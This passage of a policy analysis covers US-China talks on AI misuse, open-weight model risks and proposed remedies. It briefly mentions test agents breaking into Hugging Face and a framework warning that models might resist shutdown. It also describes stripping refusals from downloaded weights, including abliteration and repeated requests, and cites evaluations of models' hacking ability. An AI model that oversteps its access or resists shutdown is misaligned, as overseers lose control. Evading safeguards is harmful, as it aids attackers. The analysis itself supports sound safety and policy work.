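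Outbreak warnings are harder to share than reactor fuel, because a country risks travel bans and blame each time it reports a new disease. The same reluctance would hinder cooperation between the United States and China on AI-assisted biological weapons, since an honest warning could amount to admitting that a pathogen had escaped from one of the country's own laboratories.

### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. Until 2019, much of the fentanyl in the United States came directly from Chinese sellers, who stayed within the law by slightly altering the molecule whenever China banned a version of it. In May 2019, after Trump raised the matter with Xi, China banned all variants as a class.

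The ban sharply reduced direct shipments. Sellers then began shipping precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, to Mexican gangs that made it themselves. American deaths from synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Many precursors also have legal uses, so customs officers have trouble identifying illegal shipments, as they did with Khan's centrifuge parts.

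On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, China suspended its talks with the United States on drugs, climate change, cross-border crime and the return of illegal migrants. The drug talks stayed suspended for 15 months, until Presidents Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to restart them. As a concession to China, the United States removed a Chinese police forensic institute from an export blacklist. It had blacklisted the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Chinese officials had complained ever since that the United States was asking for help with drugs while cutting off the laboratory that did the testing.

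In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, and he halved them after meeting Xi in Busan that October. China soon began requiring export licences for 13 drug precursors bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada. It added three more in May 2026, but traders could still ship the chemicals through another country.

Police cooperation has also picked up. In May 2026 American officials passed on information about two Chinese suspects, and in August Chinese police arrested 21 people in Hebei and elsewhere. They were selling chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids that ended up in American prisons, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Also in August, a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years in a case that began with an American tip in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences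 men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Both accounts come from Chinese police, who naturally chose successes. But according to the same articles, the body through which the two countries exchange drug intelligence dates from 2002 and held only its 11th meeting in February 2026.

### Suspension and sanctions

Joint technical work between the United States and China has succeeded most when it involved physical items that few politicians cared about, such as research reactor fuel. AI chips are physical, but the two governments constantly fight over them. Downloadable AI models are not physical, and they also attract political attention.

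Beijing has also suspended cooperation as a punishment, and it has been careful about which talks to halt. Fentanyl kills mostly Americans, so China lost little by halting the drug talks. In 2024 it broke off nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could well suspend an exchange on AI misuse too if Washington seemed to need it more than Beijing did.

Chinese officials instead see Washington demanding help and then penalizing the country that provides it. They have a fair case. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* reports that the United States kept a 10% tariff first imposed over fentanyl even as China tightened its precursor controls in May 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and three days later Xi urged Trump to work with China on AI safety, according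 to the Global Times. But American penalties also had some results. China dropped its nuclear dealings with Iran when Washington held back civilian technology, and it turned against North Korea in 2017 when its own banks were at risk. Pressure seems to have worked when it was clear at what point Washington would lift it. Keeping the tariff after China tightened the controls it was meant to produce gives Beijing less reason to offer anything further.

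The measures that survived each breakdown in relations are useful models for an AI agreement. China's ban on fentanyl variants remained in force throughout the 15 months without talks because it was Chinese law. Ghana's reactor still runs on fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. But meetings and the sharing of tips about suspects and virus samples stopped as soon as relations worsened. If each government wrote its limits on dangerous AI help into its own law, those limits would probably survive a dispute over Taiwan. The governments would stop sharing warnings about particular attackers first, unless they had agreed beforehand to keep that channel open.

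## What have the United States and China agreed about the misuse of AI?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither has published a commitment to work with the other against terrorists or criminals who use AI. The idea of such cooperation still rests mostly on one remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May. The table separates what both governments have confirmed from what only one has said.

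| Meeting | Both governments confirm | One side alone has said | In operation, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A first official meeting on AI | | Nothing; the talks lapsed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | A policy that each side states for itself |
| Busan, October 2025 | | Xi: AI is an area for cooperation | Nothing |
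| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Officials discussed AI at trade talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | The US-China AI dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both sides will say "super intelligence" | Channel still under construction on 10 November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI, without details | Bessent: humans in all military decisions; Trump: "joint guardrails" | Nothing new that either side has announced |

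### Geneva, Lima and Busan

Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ about its subject. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military uses of AI. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing, writes that the two sides discussed AI's risks and global governance. His essay is in a CISS collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

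The delegations were also mismatched. Washington sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. Zheng Lefeng, in the Brookings collection, instead blames the two governments' different views of the threat, their different policies and the change of administration in Washington. The different views of the threat may explain the mismatch, since a government that sees American pressure as its main problem with AI will naturally send diplomats to complain about it. The two governments then went more than two years without another official conversation on AI.

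In Lima, six months after Geneva, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side's promise depended on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce the promises. The Lima statement covers the two governments' own forces, not misuse by outsiders, but several people want to use it as a template.

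At Busan in October 2025, Xi suggested that the two countries could work together on AI, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's response was unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). Sun later wrote that both sides had said they would advance cooperation on AI. He may have had better information or may have presented a Chinese offer as an agreement.

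### Bessent's protocol

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, so that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models". It is unclear which models he meant, since anyone can sign up for most of the leading ones or download a Chinese one. He may have meant only models too dangerous to release. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public.

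Three days after the summit, the White House published a list of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The list covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and North Korea, but not AI. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). He did not mention a protocol or terrorists in the remarks that newspapers quoted.

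Chinese leaders also endorsed this aim at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, where Xi urged countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and the chair's statement called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, cites both in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) as signs that the two governments are converging. Including extremist groups would reopen the old dispute over whom each government calls a terrorist.

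### The September texts

Bessent worked out the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They were meeting for trade consultations and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Having the same American official handle tariffs and AI risk gives the AI talks political weight, but it also means they could easily be drawn into a trade dispute.

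The White House published its account on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry followed on Saturday with an eight-point list. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and had "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. The Chinese ministry used almost the same words on AI. This is the firmest agreement on AI that the two governments have reached, but the quoted wording on both sides does not mention terrorists, criminals, biological weapons or cyberattacks.

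The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI". The name itself is unimportant, but the two governments will sometimes describe the same conversation differently, which matters more when only one of them reports a promise.

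Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in comments to AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. Bessent gave a partial answer in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the channel would let each side quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

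That description fits an accident such as the one in July, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Washington could assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way if such agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure. A message through the channel would at least be a first step.

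It fits misuse less well. If a criminal in Europe attacked a Chinese hospital with an American chatbot, the US government might or might not treat this as an incident involving an American model. If he had downloaded a model and run it on his own computer, its developer would probably not know about the attack and so could not report it.

Even with a clear definition, the governments might not have the information to send. No American federal law requires AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. A task force under Trump is working on ways for companies to report hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator.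 An American company that caught a customer trying to make a pathogen could therefore close the account without telling the government.

China's government has far more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, but it divides oversight of AI among several bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the main planning commission. Many of the best-qualified experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's strongest models or internal logs. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

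### Shenzhen

When Bessent spoke on 10 November, the two governments were still building the channel. He expected that they would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release at the Shenzhen meeting, but said that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

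On 19 November Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the official Chinese account, both sides also promised more cooperation on AI and drug control.

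The American side made the most specific claims about Shenzhen after its delegation had gone home. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go far beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

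On the same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Days earlier, at the summit in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might see no contradiction, since two governments can agree on guardrails without creating a global regulator.

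It is unclear whether the dialogue held the exchange promised for November. If the September wording referred to the presidents' own meeting, as the Korea Times understood it, they kept the promise. Neither government has announced a session of technical experts or said that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the dialogue could do

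Most of the detailed proposals come from people outside government. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and CISS have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Its members have compared definitions of AI terms, and scientists and policy experts in this and similar dialogues have discussed cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI. Xiao concludes from such talks that the main obstacles are political rather than technical. She would be expected to hold this view after years of meetings where experts from the two countries get on well, but the course of the official talks supports it.

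MacCarthy and Schonander make the least demanding proposal for the two governments. They want officials and engineers from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Neither side would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The talks would exclude chip controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to American models.

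This plan would be the easiest to start and the hardest for an American critic to attack as a concession, since neither side gives anything up. It would do less about safety arbitrage. If Chinese companies learned how American ones block questions about pathogens but decided that the filters cost too much, a terrorist could still use the Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that limits on release might come later, once the two sides have built some trust.

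Qi Haotian, also writing for Brookings, wants small, separate steps that build on one another. Each country would have its own companies block dangerous answers about chemistry and biology. Regulators and research institutes would exchange some technical information, and Track II members would work through hypothetical crises together. Russia's gradual disclosures at Semipalatinsk worked in much this way, but they took years. AI developers release stronger models every few months.

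Kyle Chan wants the two governments to go further and agree on common guidelines for what models may not help with, to prevent safety arbitrage between the countries. He also wants them to tell each other about attempted misuse, including sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and possible suspects. Finally, he wants them to set up official and unofficial emergency lines, partly to identify who was behind a disguised attack.

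Of Chan's proposals, the two governments have adopted only the emergency line, and in a different form. Their line is for warning each other about their own malfunctioning models, whereas Chan's would also help them work out together who was behind an attack. To handle disguised attacks, officials at both ends would need permission to discuss evidence about third parties, and neither government has said they will have it.

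Zheng thinks a deal between two countries cannot be enough, because attackers can look for weaker safeguards in any country. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines, as they did on nuclear weapons in Lima, and then promote them at the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The superpowers likewise agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty before most other countries signed it. Working through the UN would suit Beijing, which likes to present itself as the developing world's advocate, better than it would suit a US president who rejects "globalist regulation". Sun cautions that cooperation should not turn the two countries into a "G2" that governs everyone else.

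Two American proposals would move the dialogue closer to arms control. One comes from Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote. He wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Most of these would restrain the two governments, and Beijing would probably see the line on model theft as aimed at China, since Americans accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. Negotiating these issues together could delay an agreement on terrorists for years, until the two governments also agreed on military uses and espionage.

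Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls, which he thinks would not rule out cooperation on safety. He has a point that talks may not change what a misuser can get if nobody accepts any limit. But Chinese officials would be limiting their own AI while Washington worked to widen its lead, and it is hard to see why they would accept that.

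### Who sits in the room

All the proposals for technical exchange depend on sending the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander repeat a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. Cai could speak with authority but could not compare test results. They advise Washington to send officials as senior as Beijing's, along with technical experts from its own agencies.

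Neither government has many such experts to send. Delo's commentary puts the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the newest models but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. She suggests starting by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This would be more modest than a presidential hotline but probably more useful, because a call between leaders would achieve little if none of their advisers understood what had gone wrong.

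### What each side cannot say

Secrecy is an obstacle to Chan's proposal to share information about misusers. An intelligence agency that names a suspect may reveal how it found him, and the other country can use that knowledge to protect its own spies. A company's records of what a customer typed carry less of this risk because the company obtained them by running its own service, so they would be a better place to start than intelligence reports.

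Sharing company records would raise other problems. A sample of prompts about a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information, and customers' conversations are private. US officials would also worry about what the Chinese government might do with the names of Uyghur or Tibetan activists. The companies could avoid some of these problems by sharing only suspicious patterns of questions, without saying who asked them.

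### Suspicion of each other's motives

According to Asia Times (2026), many Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that the Trump administration had proposed the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected it to keep tightening controls. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

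American arguments for the talks sometimes confirm these suspicions. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials have recommended the dialogue as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

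Xiao describes each side's recent conduct as damaging. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its strong Kimi K3 model, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. She also criticises her own government for not publishing an agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Americans to propose most of the topics. Her complaint is unusually direct for a scholar at a leading Chinese university, and it suggests that Beijing has caused some of the Chinese wariness itself.

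She asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington issued its new rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the presidents met despite protests from Chinese ministries. Leaders who want a summit will evidently tolerate such restrictions, but a Chinese engineer deciding whether to describe his company's test methods to Americans is likely to be more cautious.

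Americans in turn fear losing their lead. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and after Shenzhen he said that whoever wins in super intelligence "wins". Chan suggested to AFP that Trump feels freer to approve talks because he believes the United States is ahead. If so, American support for the dialogue could weaken as Chinese models catch up, just when the United States would most need Chinese companies to refuse dangerous requests.

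The proposals overlap most on biology, and Xiao names biology and cyberattacks as the two places to start. Each government could require its companies to refuse help with biological weapons without sharing intelligence or slowing its own research. But the only mechanism the two governments have agreed to build is a channel for reporting incidents after they happen.

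## Can two governments restrict a model that anyone can download?

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. Anyone could download and run them, including for commercial use, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, which promoted the release. Four days earlier the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had complied by switching both off. Z.ai could not have switched off GLM-5.2 after publishing its weights, even if Washington and Beijing had both asked.

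### What a download removes

A company that hosts its model, as Anthropic does with Mythos, can check users, cut them off and fix its safeguards when someone finds a way around them. None of this works against someone who runs a downloaded copy, because they send nothing to the company's computers.

A downloaded model still refuses certain requests, because the developer trains it to do so and that training is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and cancels it. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

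Open-weight models make safety arbitrage much easier. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model has to find one with lax safeguards, open an account and hope the company doesn't notice. An open-weight model published in one country can be downloaded anywhere, and that country's government cannot take it back. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

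A third state may already have skilled hackers, but if it downloads the model and runs it in its own data centre, it no longer depends on a foreign supplier that could cut it off.

### Weights and uranium

In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng credits three "pillars" with keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments strictly controlled the critical materials and technology. Export rules and treaties obliged each state to regulate the companies and people under its jurisdiction. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He concludes that none of these pillars can be applied directly to AI.

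| | Highly enriched uranium | Weights of an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can make it, and a bomb takes about 25 kg | Few companies can train a leading model, but copies cost almost nothing |
| Copying | A thief leaves the owner with less | A thief leaves the owner with the original |
| Detection | Inspectors can weigh it and measure its radiation | A copy leaves no physical trace |
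| Civilian use | Reactors can run on uranium unfit for a bomb | A model that finds software flaws for repair also finds them for attack |

Zheng is right about the first pillar, since nobody can ration something that is free to copy. He may be too pessimistic about the second, because most of the companies that can train a leading model are in two countries, and each government can regulate its own companies before they publish. The two governments could agree on a rule, but it would have to take effect before a model is released.

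The third pillar is only partly in place. Both governments condemn terrorists who use AI, but neither regards publishing a strong model as wrong in itself, because most people who download one do no harm with it.

### How long before the public has it

The most capable models have consistently been closed, so defenders get a few months' warning before open models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put it at four months for the first months of 2026. In October 2026, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cyberattack capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

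AISI's July figures for hacking are similar, with open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI measured the shorter gap on 70 separate tasks and the longer one on simulated networks. It does not claim that open models will also match the sharp jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

These estimates could be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

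AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, days before its weights were due to be released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated company attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But in a separate test, Kimi K3 never completed the hardest stage, running its own code inside Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so in about half of the 41 cases.

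Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which gets less far. In a more worrying test on real software, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

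AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, so these figures do not show how far open models trail in biology.

### What open models will answer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the model's willingness to help with potentially harmful requests as well as its skill. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step without a stated motive. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct.

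The American models in that comparison were closed, and CAISI ran them with their developers' filters on, so the result can't show whether an American open model would do better. American companies do publish open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. In May, Epoch AI scored gpt-oss-120b at 141 on its index of general capability, well below the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 152.

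MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, call Chinese open models riskier than American ones because an evaluation found that Kimi K2.5 refuses requests about bioweapons less reliably. Weaker refusals matter when a misuser is careless or lazy, but the danger from anyone willing to strip them out depends on the knowledge the model contains. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

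### Distillation

A developer can narrow the gap with a stronger model by distillation, which means sending that model a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights. It gets much of the benefit of someone else's expensive training for the price of the answers, and the original company's customer checks and filters do not carry over to the new model.

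It is hard to prove from outside that one model was distilled from another, partly because two models can resemble each other if they learned from the same public text. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

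Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so a model that refuses to write attack code, or that the public cannot use, provides no attack code to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 does so much worse at attacks than the leading American models. If that is right, refusals on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But a developer can still train those skills directly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

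### A game with two releases

Suppose the United States and China each have a model strong enough to help with a mass attack, and each can either keep the weights private or publish them without effective safeguards. In this invented example, a release by either country adds 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would cost each of them $1 trillion, so each expects to lose $40 billion a year. A second release adds no risk, because attackers already have what they need. A country that releases alone gains business and influence worth $20 billion a year. If both release, each gains $10 billion a year.

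| Result for the US, then China | Lone release earns 20 | Lone release earns 60 | Lone release earns 20, and a third country releases anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guard their weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −40, −40 |
| Only the US releases | −20, −40 | 20, −40 | −20, −40 |
| Both release | −30, −30 | −30, −30 | −30, −30 |

If the gain from releasing alone is 20, each power does best by copying the other. If China guards its weights, the United States gets 0 by guarding and −20 by releasing. If China releases, the United States gets −40 by guarding and −30 by releasing. Guarding is therefore stable with modest trust, because it is the better choice for each power whenever it thinks the chance that the other will guard is above one in three.

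If the gain from being the only one to release rises to 60, each power does better by releasing its model, whatever the other does. Both then release and end up at −30, although each could have had 0 if neither released. The incentive changes once that gain exceeds 40, the loss from the added risk.

The agreement could hold if the two powers face the same choice every year. A power that releases alone gains 20 in the first year, but if its rival responds with its own release, it loses 30 in every later year, so it is worse off overall by the second year. Neither power could cheat in secret, because its rival would see the public download. But the threat of retaliation helps only before the first release, which cannot be undone.

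If a third country releases an equally dangerous model, the two powers no longer have a reason to restrict theirs. Both face the loss of 40 anyway, and each does better by taking its share of the market. South Korea, France and others already train notable models. If the third country's model adds less than 2 points of risk instead of 4, however, it remains stable for both powers to guard their models. Two powers can therefore restrict only models well ahead of anything others have published, and they would have to keep raising the threshold.

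Real governments do not know these numbers and may disagree about them. A government that estimated the added risk at 1 point would expect a loss of 10, and would release alone even for a gain of 20. The decision to release also usually belongs to a company, which gets the gain but bears almost none of the national loss. Z.ai's total revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. A government that wanted to guard would therefore have to make its companies do it.

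### What the two governments allow

The United States has no restrictions on open models. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that a Biden administration report recommended none in July 2024, and that President Trump's AI Action Plan praised such models for their "geostrategic value" in July 2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House has since set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, which reportedly excludes open ones. American policy is therefore stricter on closed models, which a company can still switch off, than on open models, which it can't switch off once people have downloaded them.

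China's position is changing. In a July 2026 speech to the Shanghai AI conference, Xi Jinping told attendees to "encourage open source and openness" and also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government insists on both aims and has not decided how to balance them.

China's guidance on safety has mostly been voluntary. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) reports that seventeen companies made safety commitments through an industry alliance. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, a standards committee published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, warning that the strongest models might get around their protections and resist being shut down. Actualno also cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis that developers had published safety test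 results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese models.

On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed binding rules. A company would need an export licence for a model's weights if the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure. Exporters had to start registering such transfers immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson.

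These rules might keep dangerous models from terrorists, but that does not seem to be their main purpose. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect Chinese technology. The draft does not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule is final. They could also avoid the controls by designing models just under 2 trillion parameters. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models without yet doing so.

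The draft is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also push the strongest models towards safer distribution. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Companies can check users and refuse requests on those channels.

### The case for openness

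Defenders need strong models too, and some cannot get the closed ones. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test agents broke into it in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (The Next Web). Epoch's Firefox result supports Papadatos, since the attacks worked before users received the fix.

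Open models also matter to countries that cannot build their own. Users pay only for computing, keep their data at home and do not depend on a foreign company's goodwill. Since the American order in June, that independence no longer looks like a theoretical benefit. Indian businesses use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a licence requirement would make future versions uncertain. A US-Chinese ban on open weights would deny useful tools to dozens of governments to keep them from a few criminals, and American and Chinese companies would profit from selling access instead.

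Beijing gives the most weight to the argument about competition. Chinese companies won users abroad by giving their models away, so MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any American pressure on open models as an attempt to hold it back. They propose that the two sides instead work on the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem.

American companies have the opposite interest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models with near-frontier cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with such models, but AISI, which has no competing product, also calls their release a persistent and irreversible risk.

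### Four remedies

**Tests before release** are only useful if testers try the model as a misuser could, with its refusals removed and no outside filters. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that a Western government can examine a Chinese model before its weights are released. It came four days before the planned release, found that the safeguards did not prevent attacks, and gave neither institute any power to stop the release. A joint rule could require each government to test its own companies' models and act on the results.

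In August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Two weeks is enough to fix some serious software flaws, but many hospitals and small companies take much longer to install the fixes. A two-week delay would do little against biological weapons, because no one can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time.

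**Filtered training data.** A developer can leave dangerous material, such as detailed papers on making viruses more harmful, out of a model's training data. Users who remove the model's refusals still can't get knowledge it never learned. Similarly, the reactor fuel that American and Chinese engineers designed for Ghana kept the civilian use and removed the military one. A determined user could still train the model on the missing papers, but he would first have to find them and know which ones mattered.

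Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to break software. Z.ai writes in its description of *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the final stage of training. This was probably not a complete surprise, since Axios reports that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of their latest models before release, but someone would have to try to train the skills back in to judge how well that worked.

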